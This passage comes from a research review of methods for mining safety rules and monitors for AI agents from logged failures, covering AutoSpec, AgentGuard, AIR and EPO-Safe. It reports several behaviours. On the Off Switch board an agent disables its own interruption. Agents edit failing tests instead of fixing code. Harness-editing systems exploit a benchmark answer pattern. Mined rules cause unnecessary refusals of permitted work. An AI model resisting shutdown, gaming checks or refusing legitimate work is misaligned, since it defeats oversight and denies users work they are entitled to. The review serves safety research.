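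Java programs also have fixed interfaces. The action "ask for the next item" has the same name and meaning in all 200 projects that Legunsen and colleagues studied, so they could apply the same rule to every project. An agent, by contrast, can delete a file with any of several commands, through a script it has just written, or by asking another program to do it. The problem with the flushing rule shows that predicates can be wrong even when the possible actions are well defined.

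Finally, tests of ordinary programs are mostly repeatable. Oca depends on this, because it treats a newly failing test as a sign that an inserted invariant has interfered with the program. Arvan and colleagues therefore removed tests that pass or fail unpredictably, and they excluded seven of 13 suitable projects because the software for detecting such tests did not run on them. But agents often take different actions when they repeat the same task. If an agent fails after a developer adds a mined rule, the developer may need many more runs to find out whether the rule caused the failure.

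## How well do rules learned by logical search hold on new agent tasks?

A developer who already has hand-written rules can use labeled traces to correct them instead of mining new ones. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this with rules written in the AgentSpec language. Their tool, AutoSpec, learns from both safe and violating traces, so it avoids the problem of learning only from failures.

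Each label covers a whole trace, while each rule checks one event at a time and blocks it if a certain combination of predicates is true. AutoSpec counts a trace as unsafe if any rule blocks any of its events.

### Correcting a rule one mistake at a time

AutoSpec combines two older techniques. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one program proposes a solution, a second looks for cases where it fails, and the first uses those cases to propose a better one. In inductive logic programming, a solver receives background facts, examples that a rule must cover and examples that it must not cover, and searches for a simple logical rule that fits them.

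AutoSpec repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to all the labeled traces and collects the misses and false alarms.
2. It tells the solver which predicates are true at each event of these traces. The solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in every miss and in no false alarm.
3. It turns the solver's predicates into possible edits. An extra condition or an exception makes a rule narrower, dropping a condition makes it broader, and an additional rule covers cases that the others miss. Some candidates combine several edits, since fixing a miss can create new false alarms.
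4. It tests every candidate on all the labeled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. If no candidate improves on the current rules, it stops.

The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of blocked traces that are violating, with recall, which is the share of violating traces that the rules block:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A rule that blocks one violating trace and nothing else has perfect precision but very low recall, so its F1 is low.

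The solver can use only the predicates people supply, 16 to 24 for each kind of agent. Ma and colleagues suggest that developers can use any mistakes left at the end to find where they need a new predicate.

### The network-call example

The paper illustrates the method with 10 violating traces, 15 safe ones and a rule that blocks every network call. In the first round, this rule wrongly blocks nine harmless scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers, which raises precision to 0.75. In the second round, it finds a violating script that the rule misses. The script sends credentials (such as passwords) to an outside computer through a separate process, so the predicate for network calls is false. The solver picks out two other predicates, "reads credentials" and "contacts an outside host", and AutoSpec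 adds a second rule. Together, the two rules block any event for which this formula is true:

(net_call ∧ ¬pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

This rule looks sensible, but simpler rules also fit the mistakes that the solver received. In the paper's table of facts for the second round, the new predicates "reads credentials" and "contacts an outside host" are both true of the missed script and false of the two false alarms, so either would separate them on its own. A solver that minimizes the number of predicates should therefore return one of them instead of the pair. A ban on reading credentials would stop an agent from logging in to a service that the user had asked it to use. The test on all the labeled traces in step 4 could favour the pair, but only if some safe trace reads credentials or contacts an outside host.

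The new rule would also never block the script in the example, because AutoSpec's rules check single events and, according to the paper, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the outside host at another. Ma and colleagues themselves mention reading credentials and then calling an outside service as a risk that comes from combining harmless actions. To catch it, a developer would need either a predicate that tracks earlier events, such as "has read credentials during this run", which the paper allows, or a formula with time operators, which it leaves to future work.

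### Scores on held-out tasks

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of coding agents and 100 traces of simulated household robots. For the coding agents, they took 91 traces with violations from a benchmark of risky programs and had the language model GPT-5.1-Codex generate 100 safe ones. The robot traces come from a benchmark of household tasks, and 52 of them contain violations. In each domain, they used a random 70% of the traces for learning and the other 30% for testing.

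| | Coding agents | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the learning traces | 0.973 | 0.889 |
| F1 on held-out traces | 0.957 | 0.842 |
| Precision on held-out traces | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Recall on held-out traces | 0.917 | 0.889 |

The rules did only slightly worse on held-out traces, so they did not just fit the traces they were learned from. The paper's headline scores are higher, at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots. The paper also calls these held-out scores, but the robot figures add up to 52 violating traces, which is all those in the data. The 70/30 test is therefore better evidence.

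The paper does not give error counts for this test, but its percentages nearly determine them. For code, the rules most likely caught 22 of 24 violating traces and raised no false alarms. With so few traces, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. For the robots, the scores are consistent with the rules catching 16 of 18 violating traces and blocking 4 of 12 safe ones.

The F1 score of 0.842 overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because more than half of the robot traces contain violations. If only one run in a hundred contained a violation and the rules kept the same error rates, they would wrongly flag about 330 of every 1,000 runs, and F1 would drop to about 0.05.

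### Did the rules find what was wrong?

Ma and colleagues conclude from the code results that the rules "capture genuine unsafe patterns rather than memorizing examples". The small drop in F1 supports the claim that the rules don't just memorize examples. It is harder to establish that they capture genuine unsafe patterns, because a spurious rule based on an incidental feature can also do well on held-out traces that share that feature.

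The coding traces make this quite likely. The researchers told the language model to write harmless programs that resembled the risky ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from those predicates, so the instruction made the two groups easier to separate. The model evidently didn't always succeed, since the original expert rules still raised 31 false alarms in the paper's main comparison. The violating and safe programs also came from different sources. *RedCode* (2024), the benchmark that supplied the violating ones, describes how the first risky programs were written by hand and the collection was then expanded with help from AI. Any stylistic habit that a predicate happens to detect could therefore distinguish the two sources, in both the learning traces and the held-out ones.

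The held-out coding tasks were also not very new. The violating traces cover 25 categories of risk, with at most four traces in each. If a category has four traces and one is held out, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the other three is among the learning traces. *AIR* (2026), which tests another system of agent rules on tasks from the same benchmark, notes that tasks within a category are so similar that one rule often covers them all. A qualitatively different risk usually required an additional rule. A random split therefore mostly tests whether a rule recognises another version of a familiar risk, and holding out entire categories would be a much harder test.

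Moving to a different benchmark would be harder still, even for hand-written rules. In Zhang and Jiang's *Owner-Harm* (2026), a system that combines such rules with a language model caught all 176 harmful scenarios in one benchmark but only 4 of 27 attacks in another with different tools. The rules alone caught one of those 27.

In the robot data, the labels and the predicates use nearly the same categories. The researchers labeled a run as violating if, for example, the robot approached a danger zone without precautions or carried liquid near electronics, and the predicates include "near a danger zone" and "carrying liquid". The solver therefore only had to work out how to combine the predicates. This is useful if the labeling criteria match what the robot's owners want, but an owner who rejects an action because it was annoying or badly timed may be using a criterion that no predicate covers.

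The learning sets were also small, with about 134 coding traces and 70 robot traces. The bound for random traces requires more than 400, even for a single rule with exceptions over 16 predicates. The rules may well be better than the bound guarantees, but the evidence for this comes from the held-out scores and has the same weaknesses.

### What the logic solver added

Ma and colleagues also tested a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by simple counts instead of using the solver. On code, it raised no false alarms but caught only 12 of 38 violating traces. Its F1 was 0.480, lower than the 0.698 of the expert rules it was supposed to improve. They attribute this result to overfitting.

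Their figures don't show overfitting, however. Overfitted rules do well on the learning traces and worse on new ones. This version had perfect precision and a recall of 0.316 on both, so its rules were already too narrow on the learning traces. AutoSpec accepts an edit only if it improves the score on the learning traces, so this version could have ended at 0.480 there only if its starting rules scored even lower. That would be surprising for expert rules that scored 0.698 on the other traces. Perhaps this version started from a weaker rule, as in another experiment in the paper, where learning on the coding traces began with a single predicate that blocked nothing.

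The robot results are clearer evidence that the solver helps. Both versions started from expert rules with an F1 of 0.493, which caught 17 of the 52 violating traces without any false alarms. With the solver, F1 rose to 0.933 in five rounds, compared with 0.758 without it. These scores are on the traces used for learning, so they show that the solver finds better-fitting rules, but not how much of the advantage carries over to new tasks.

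A language model that judged each robot trace after seeing ten labeled examples had an F1 of 0.881. The mined rules scored 0.842 on held-out traces, though the two figures come from different sets of traces. The mined rules have the advantage of giving the same answer every time, and practitioners found them easier to understand and correct.

### State machines built from agent runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built one finite-state machine from each collection of agent runs, without needing labels. They first reduced every message in a run to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". Each machine has a state for each activity, plus a starting state, and an arrow from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in the recorded runs. The researchers dropped an arrow if that step occurred only once, unless dropping it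 would leave a state with no way out. For twelve public collections, the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

We can read such a machine as a rule that allows a run only if every pair of neighbouring activities has occurred before. On average, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. On the collections where the researchers tested artificial sequences, the machines rejected all the random ones and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

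But knowing whether a run fits the machine doesn't help predict whether it will fail. Cho and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. The fit to the machine scored 0.5, the same as guessing. This is unsurprising, because the researchers built the machines from successful and failed runs together. Building separate machines for successes and failures doesn't always help either. In their customer-service data, the two kinds of machine had the same structure. The failed runs used the same steps as the successful ones, but in different proportions.

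To predict failures, the researchers therefore added labels and trained a classifier on details such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 to 0.941. It was 0.894 on the only collection labeled for safety. In the others, failure meant not completing the task. The classifier predicts well, but long messages and repeated errors are signs that an agent is struggling, and an agent can take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong folder, without showing those signs.

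The researchers also tried a simple monitor that flags runs that cycle a lot between activities or include too few different ones. On one collection of coding runs, it had an F1 of 0.904. However, 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The reported precision and recall imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs.

Looping also means different things in different tasks. In the same coding runs, failures contained an average of 54.8 loops and successes 25.3. In a collection of web-browsing runs, successes contained more loops than failures (9.9 against 6.4), probably because finding something on a website often requires going back and trying another page. A rule against looping mined from the coding failures would therefore tend to interrupt web agents that were doing well.

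Predicates written by people can supply some of the missing information about what matters. *ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a state machine from agent runs, but with a probability for each step, and uses it to estimate the risk that the agent will reach an unsafe state. People define the unsafe states in advance, for example as a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. Cho and colleagues had no such predicates for their data, so they reimplemented the method with activity names. Its average AUROC on five collections was 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their own classifier. This result is weak evidence of how well *ProbGuard* works with proper predicates, but it suggests that the method depends heavily on them. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which also derives small state machines from agent runs, has no results yet for unseen tasks or agents.

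### Rules mined from driving simulations

In most of these experiments, the intended property exists only in people's judgments. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, studied a case where they could write it down exactly. In their first simulation, a self-driving car follows a black car, and a run is safe if

G (5 < d < 15)

where d is the distance between the cars. In the second, the car has to change lanes without hitting traffic cones. The simulator records the exact distances, but a real car has to rely on its sensors. The researchers therefore used the distances only to label the runs, and mined rules about what the car's camera and software could detect. The rules had to predict a violation 100 simulation steps ahead.

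The researchers used 2,000 runs for learning and 400 for testing in each simulation. About 15% of the runs in the first simulation and 5% in the second were violating. The researchers' program starts with a random formula in signal temporal logic, chooses suitable numbers for it, and repeatedly replaces part of the formula. It always keeps a change that improves the formula and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck too early. The researchers mined ten formulas, each from a separate batch of 200 runs, and combined their results, giving more weight to a formula when a run satisfied or violated it by a wide margin.

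| Simulation | F1 of the mined rules | F1 of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0.84 | 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 |
| Avoiding traffic cones | 0.83 | 0.08, 0.00 and 0.07 |

The earlier methods did so badly because they tried to minimise the total number of errors, which favours allowing everything when most runs are safe. One of them returned the formula "true", which allows every run. In the first simulation, two of the methods caught none of the 69 violating test runs but judged 83% of all runs correctly. Nesterini and colleagues avoided this by measuring the shares of misses and false alarms separately and adding a large penalty if either exceeded 70%. Their rules caught 53 of the 69 violating runs on average. Anyone who mines rules from agent logs, where violating runs are probably much rarer, will need a similar correction.

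The held-out runs came from the same simulator as the learning runs, with different starting positions and other random variations. An F1 of 0.84 therefore shows that the rules work under familiar conditions. One of the mined formulas shows how they might fail elsewhere:

F[321,∞) G (black_pixels < 37.6)

The learned rule is that from some point after step 321, the camera image always contains fewer than 38 black pixels. A recording that lasts beyond step 321 satisfies this rule exactly when its last image contains fewer than 38. The researchers point out that the rule makes sense, since when a car gets too close to a black object, its camera will record more black pixels. But the intended property is about distance, regardless of the colour of the car in front. That car was always black in these simulations, so the test could not reveal the difference. If it were white, the self-driving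 car could run into it without the black pixel count ever reaching 38.

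## How well do rules written by language models from agent failures hold on new tasks?

The search program that mined the rule about black pixels could combine only the measurements people had supplied. A language model that read the same recordings might use its background knowledge to write "keep a safe distance from the car in front". Three systems from 2026 write rules like this for agents, in ordinary English, after a failure. Large safety gains are reported for all three, but only AgentGuard has results on held-out tasks.

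### From 461 failures to 15 rules

*AgentGuard* starts from 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. The researchers set aside 100 tasks for testing and made rules from the 461 failures on the other 282. Reviewers had already marked the one wrong action in each of these failures, so AgentGuard did not have to find it. Most developers don't have labels like these. *LiSA* (2026), which also builds safety policies from failures, assumes only occasional reports from users.

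For each failure, AgentGuard records the situation, the wrong action, its outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of the work. It then turns this record into a five-part rule. In the paper's example, a user asked an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, but the agent changed the failing test instead of the faulty code.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The situation in which the rule applies | The task is to fix the code, and a test exposes the bug. |
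| Do not | The action to avoid | Change the test so that it no longer fails. |
| Unless | An exception | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test. |
| Instead | A safe way to continue | Fix the code and run the test again. |
| Apply at | The stage of the work | Changing the project and checking the result |

A rule against ever editing tests would also fit this failure, but without the "unless" part, it would stop an agent from repairing a faulty test when a user had asked it to.

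AgentGuard then merges the 461 draft rules into 15, or about one for every 31 failures. It combines duplicates, and it absorbs a specific rule into a more general one only if the general rule does not restrict any more legitimate behaviour. Rules that call for different responses stay separate. Without safe traces, AgentGuard has to use background knowledge to judge which legitimate behaviour a general rule would restrict.

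The finished rules leave out many incidental features of the failures behind them. One, for example, tells the agent to work out and preview exactly which files it is about to change, and to stop if the effect is unexpectedly broad. An agent that followed this rule would probably have noticed that the junctions in the September deletion led to working files, even though the rule mentions neither junctions nor Windows. But the agent has to decide what counts as "unexpectedly broad". AgentGuard sorts the rules into five groups and has the agent read the relevant ones before it acts, but no software blocks an action that breaks them.

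### Results on the held-out tasks

The researchers ran each of the 100 held-out tasks three times with the rules and three times without. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Each task had several legitimate steps and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. A good agent would deal with the problem and still do the rest of the work.

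| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

"Abnormal" behavior includes safety violations, but also going beyond the task, damaging the project or its surroundings, recovering badly from an error, and reporting something the evidence does not support. Full success means the agent did nothing abnormal, handled the planted problem correctly and finished all the legitimate work that was still possible.

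The drop in abnormal runs (95% interval 33.0 to 51.7 percentage points) and the rise in full success (5.3 to 21.7 points) are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in completed legitimate work is less certain, since its interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3.

The agent became safer mostly without giving up legitimate work. Reviewers judged that the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of these they blocked no legitimate work. They blocked some in the other 29, and in 26 further runs they blocked legitimate work without preventing an abnormal action. Learning rules only from failures predictably leads to unnecessary refusals.

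### How far the AgentGuard results carry over

Every test run began from the same copy of Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. The results therefore give little information about other kinds of software, and none about agents that do work other than programming.

It matters more that all 100 held-out tasks contained planted problems. The tasks were new, but their problems were of the same general kinds as those in the tasks that had produced the rules. An agent that expected something to be wrong with every task would have been right every time, but in ordinary work the same expectation could make it refuse or interrupt harmless tasks.

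Nobody has measured how often the rules cause refusals on tasks without a planted problem. The rate could well be below 19.3%, because a common mistake was to abandon the remaining work after a rule had applied to the planted problem. But even at a low rate, unnecessary refusals could outnumber the problems the rules help with. If one ordinary task in 100 contained such a problem, the rules helped as often as in the test, and they caused unnecessary refusals on 2% of the other 99 tasks, the developer would get about five unnecessary refusals for each problem the rules helped the agent handle.

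The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules, because the traces included the text of the rules. Three people judged every run independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87), but their agreement doesn't rule out bias from a shared expectation. Such bias is unlikely to matter much for judging whether the agent changed a file. It could matter more for judging whether a refusal was necessary or whether a final report went beyond the evidence. An effect of 42 points probably wouldn't disappear with blind reviewers, but it might shrink.

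### Blocking rules written after an incident

The system in *AIR* writes a rule immediately after each incident. People write the incident checks in advance. After every step that uses a relevant tool, the agent examines its surroundings and decides whether a check's condition is true. If it is, the agent carries out the repair the check prescribes, abandons the task, and then writes a blocking rule based on its plan, its action and the result. On later tasks, AIR compares each plan with this rule before the agent acts, and blocks the action if they match.

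In the paper's example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a system file that lists user accounts into an unprotected folder. The incident check tests whether a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder. The new blocking rule applies when the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders".

The incident check depends on whether the file is sensitive, but the blocking rule depends on where the file came from. The rule would therefore block copying the computer's time-zone settings, which would be harmless and useful for a configuration report. It would also let an agent copy a user's private login key from the home folder into a shared project, because the home folder isn't a system directory. The paper correctly points out that the rule still allows the agent to copy ordinary project files, but the incident was wrong because the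 file was sensitive, not because of where it came from.

To test the blocking rules, the researchers sampled risky tasks for three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5, and ran the tasks in three rounds. The first round had no blocking rules. The second used the rules written during the first, and the agents could add to or correct them after any further incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final rules |
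|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Coding agent | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Web-browsing agent | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The agents ran the same tasks in every round, so the paper's experiment shows that the rules prevent the incidents they came from, but not that they prevent incidents on held-out tasks, which is much harder. The paper's conclusion that the rules "generalize beyond individual tasks" has some support, because a typical rule must have covered several tasks for 11 rules to prevent nearly all of the robot's 67 incidents.

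The results are hard to interpret without safe tasks, because blocking every plan would have reduced the incidents to zero even faster. The appendix that describes the three rounds gives only incident counts on risky tasks, and the paper reports no test of the generated blocking rules on safe tasks. It does report zero false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browsing tasks, but these figures are for the hand-written incident checks.

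The safe robot tasks would have suited such a test well, because the researchers chose them to resemble the risky ones. In one risky task, for instance, the robot puts a fork in the microwave, and in the matching safe task it puts in a potato. A rule that blocked all microwave use would have wrongly blocked the potato task.

Even for the hand-written checks, too few safe tasks were tested for zero false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is near zero. A check that wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe tasks would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 50 tasks. For 35 tasks, the corresponding rate is 8.2%. The browsing agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks because it could not handle the websites, so many of those runs may have ended before the agent did anything that a check could have wrongly flagged.

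The researchers also had GPT-5 write incident checks, based on three hand-written examples and descriptions of risky tasks. Some were too narrow, such as "put metal fork in microwave", which misses other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't identify a particular danger and leads to false alarms. These checks are separate from the blocking rules from the three rounds, but a model could easily make the same mistakes when writing blocking rules.

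The generated checks detected about 96% of the robot's incidents. However, the vague microwave check would also do very well on that measure, because it would detect every fire in a microwave. The researchers recommend that people review and correct generated checks. *SHE* (2026) takes another approach: each rule contains a "benign exemption", and a separate record pairs blocked cases with allowed ones. This gives whoever maintains the rules some near misses to test them on.

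### Rules learned from one-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a language model can work out a safety rule from far less information. His system, EPO-Safe, has a model plan moves on a small board. The model can see its reward but not a hidden score that also reflects what the board's designers wanted. After each attempt, the model receives a warning for every dangerous step, with no reason given, so it gets one bit of information per step.

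After three attempts, the model reads its plans, rewards and warnings and writes up to ten rules. It carries only these rules into the next round. Gallego ran three rounds on each of five boards from a public collection and repeated the whole procedure three times.

One board, Off Switch, has a square marked I that freezes the agent in half of all attempts, and a button marked B that disables this interruption. The direct route earns 42 points if the agent isn't frozen, which averages about 21 across all attempts. The detour to press the button always earns 38, so it scores better on average. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone and accept that it might be stopped.

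The next table gives the median hidden scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Off Switch scores leave out attempts in which the agent was frozen. The last column shows how much of the score without false warnings remained when harmless steps also had a 50% chance of triggering a warning.

| Board | Learning with warnings | Learning from reward alone | No learning | Score kept with false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
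| Side Effects | 43 | 35 | 38 | 81% |
| Off Switch | 42 | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 | 41% |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 100% |
| Whisky & Gold | 44 | 44 | −4 | 100% |

The warnings clearly helped on some boards. On Boat Race, the model behaved well without learning anything, but when it learned from reward alone, it wrote rules that led it to race the wrong way round. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model that learned from reward alone received the message "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones, so its feedback was misleading as well as less informative.

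The results with false warnings are harder to interpret. Scores fell by 15% on average, with the largest drop on Absent Supervisor, from 41 to 17. But the three runs on that board without false warnings had ended at 17, 25 and 41. On Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35, which was also the lowest of the three scores without false warnings. These drops may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Gallego did not test missing warnings, which he expects to be more harmful. Incident logs have this problem because many failures are never reported.

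The rules describe the boards on which the model learned them, not what the designers wanted. Gallego describes the rules as correct reasoning about the hidden hazards, and they are correct for those boards.

| Board | Designers' purpose | Learned rule | A new layout where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Don't disable the interruption. | Avoid cell B; cell I is safe. | The button has another letter. |
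| Side Effects | Don't push a box into a corner it can't leave. | Entering X from the north is dangerous; from the west it is safe. | The corner lies to the east of the box. |
| Absent Supervisor | Behave the same whether or not a supervisor is present. | Never step on C. | The forbidden shortcut is a door. |
| Whisky & Gold | Don't take an item that makes your later moves random. | Treat W as a wall. | W marks a harmless item that the task requires. |

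The rule "avoid cell B" would still work if the designers moved the button that disables the interruption but kept its letter. If they changed the letter, the agent could press the button without breaking the rule. The agent could also follow the rule but disable the interruption another way, perhaps by pushing a box onto the square marked I. If B marked a bridge on the new board, the rule would needlessly keep the agent off it.

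On Side Effects, the learned rule could be harmful in a new layout. It classifies approaching the box from the west as safe, which would lead the agent to push the box into a corner if one lay to the east. In the second round on Off Switch, the model recorded an eight-move route (down once, left five times, down twice) as the "validated" path. On a different board, this route could run into a wall or cross the button.

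The warnings on Off Switch fit both "avoid cell B" and "do not disable the interruption", because the two rules forbid the same moves on that board. Changing the letters and adding another way to disable the switch would distinguish the two rules. Gallego repeated the experiment with five written scenarios, such as a database migration, and the model reached zero warnings in all of them by the third and last round. But the model learned new rules from new warnings in each scenario, so this shows that the learning method works in other settings but not whether the rules still work on new tasks.

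### Would other rules have worked as well?

AgentGuard's rules might improve an agent's behaviour simply because any list of rules makes the agent more careful. To test this, researchers need to compare the mined rules with other rules of similar length, as well as with no rules. *AgentGuard* does not include this comparison.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, compared rule files for ordinary programming. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, different rule files while it fixed bugs in Python projects. They used 58 tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts, so the rules could either help or hurt.

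| Rules | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Carefully selected by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three files drawn at random from the internet | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as carefully selected ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than those for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than their content.

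The evidence that rules help at all is weaker than it looks. None of the seven sets of rules differed from no rules by a statistically significant amount. The researchers rely on the fact that all seven beat the agent without rules, which they calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But all seven were compared with the same runs without rules, so if those runs happened to go badly, every set would look good. When the researchers ran the agent without rules three more times for another experiment, it solved 60.3% of the same tasks on average. Compared with that average, four of the seven sets did worse, one did equally well, and only the random and the carefully selected rules did better.

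Another experiment suggests that the content of some rules may matter. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time on 35 tasks. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" (don't reorganise code that has nothing to do with the bug) reduced the success rate by 20 points. All three rules that clearly seemed to help were prohibitions, and all four that seemed to hurt were positive instructions, such as "follow code style". This would be encouraging for mined safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions. However, one of the three helpful rules, which prohibited installing new software packages, was among the worst when used alone on 17 tasks that the agent could normally solve. The agent failed four of these tasks with the rule, though it also fails about two without any rules.

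These experiments measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it behaved safely. AgentGuard raised the rate at which agents handled planted problems correctly by 37.7 points, much more than the 13.8 points that random rules added in these experiments, so a general increase in care is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A harder test would be to tell the agent, in one sentence, that the task may contain a trap and that it should refuse unsafe steps, ask about unclear ones and finish the rest. If that sentence worked as well as the 15 rules, mining the 461 failures would have added very little.

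The effect of rules may also depend on the agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that a file of rules lowered one of four coding agents' scores on hidden tests by a third, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in only 5 of the 90 steps where software was ready to stop them, and it stopped all five attempts. When violations are this rare, a developer can easily credit a rule with preventing a violation that would not have happened anyway. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed past failures on a current model in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), and three of the four he could test did not recur even without their fixes.

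### Overfitting when software updates the rules

Some developers now use an AI system to read an agent's failures, edit its harness (the instructions, tools and other software around the agent), test the result and repeat. Mined rules are one kind of edit such a system can make.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes to an agent's harness help on new tasks, using a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They let the system learn from 45 tasks, used 10 to choose the best version of the harness, and held out the remaining 34. Across three models, the agents solved an average of 63.2% of the held-out tasks both before and after the changes. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4, and the third stayed the same.

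The researchers attribute this to severe overfitting, but the result may mainly show that the edits achieved little on this benchmark. In a separate experiment, the system learned from all 89 tasks and the researchers tested it on those same tasks. The success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement to lose on new tasks. The rate reached 79.0% only when the agent had five attempts at each task and needed just one success, and repeating the task with the original harness did even better. The edits helped a great deal on long computer games, where the agents had more to learn. However, the system adapted the harness to each game separately and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the results don't show whether the edits would help elsewhere.

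*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found clearer evidence of overfitting. The researchers looked for shortcuts in edited harnesses, disabled each one with as small a change as possible, and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. In the 21 cases with a significant improvement, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain. Another 14% came from extra computation, which the original harness could also have used.

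One benchmark consisted of difficult multiple-choice questions in mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for learning, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time. Three systems for editing harnesses found this pattern and added a rule to choose that option.

The held-out questions had the same quirk. With its edited harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained this option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall held-out score of 60% would look like real mathematical ability to anyone who did not separate the two groups. AgentGuard's results on held-out tasks could be misleading in a similar way, because every one of those tasks contains a planted problem. Researchers could check by scoring the rules on kinds of problems absent from the 461 failures and on tasks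 with no planted problem.

Edits to a harness can fail to generalise even when no shortcuts are found in them. On a benchmark of software bugs, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in four of the five cases where the edits had helped, yet two of those four edited harnesses did worse than the original on held-out bugs. Using a separate set of tasks to choose between versions of a harness wasn't a reliable fix either. Across all their benchmarks, it improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other 6.

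Safe behaviour may also carry over to new tasks less well than ordinary skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to manage customer records by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. On new tasks, the model's imitation error rose only from 15.8 to 16.9 with the unsafe teacher, but from 16.5 to 25.9 with the safe one. The researchers trained the model instead of giving it written rules, so the result may not apply to mined rules. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rule will keep an agent safe on a new task just because the agent can do the task.

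Using more varied failures makes shortcuts less rewarding. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that learns from five benchmarks in different fields at once, so each edit has to work for all of them. The researchers also test the system on five benchmarks it did not use in its first stage of learning. A rule to choose the option about a stronger result would be useless on most of these, and an agent that refused whenever something looked unusual would probably lose points on several.

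## Do the rules still apply when the agent or its surroundings change?

The experiments on held-out tasks changed what the agent had to do but mostly kept its model and tools the same. In practice, developers replace models every few months, add tools and move agents to new computers. A mined rule that worked before such a change can fail afterwards, because the same action may have different consequences or because the agent no longer makes the mistake the rule was meant to prevent.

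Robotics researchers have studied one version of this problem mathematically. Suppose a car is heading for a tree. The failure set contains every state in which harm has already happened, which here means the car is touching the tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states plus every state from which the driver can no longer avoid the harm. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If there is no room to steer around the tree, a car 20 metres away at that speed is in the tube but not in the failure set. With brakes half as strong, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, which enlarges the tube without changing the failure set.

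### What a program learns from safe driving

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, asked which of the two sets a program finds through inverse constraint learning. The program receives demonstrations from an expert who never breaks the constraint, and the reward the expert was pursuing, such as reaching a destination quickly. If the expert passed up a faster route, the program infers that something on that route was off limits.

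Their main lemma compares an expert who avoids the failure set F with one who avoids the whole tube, BRT(F). If π is a policy (a way of choosing actions) and P(π) is its performance, then

argmax {P(π) : π never enters F} = argmax {P(π) : π never enters BRT(F)}

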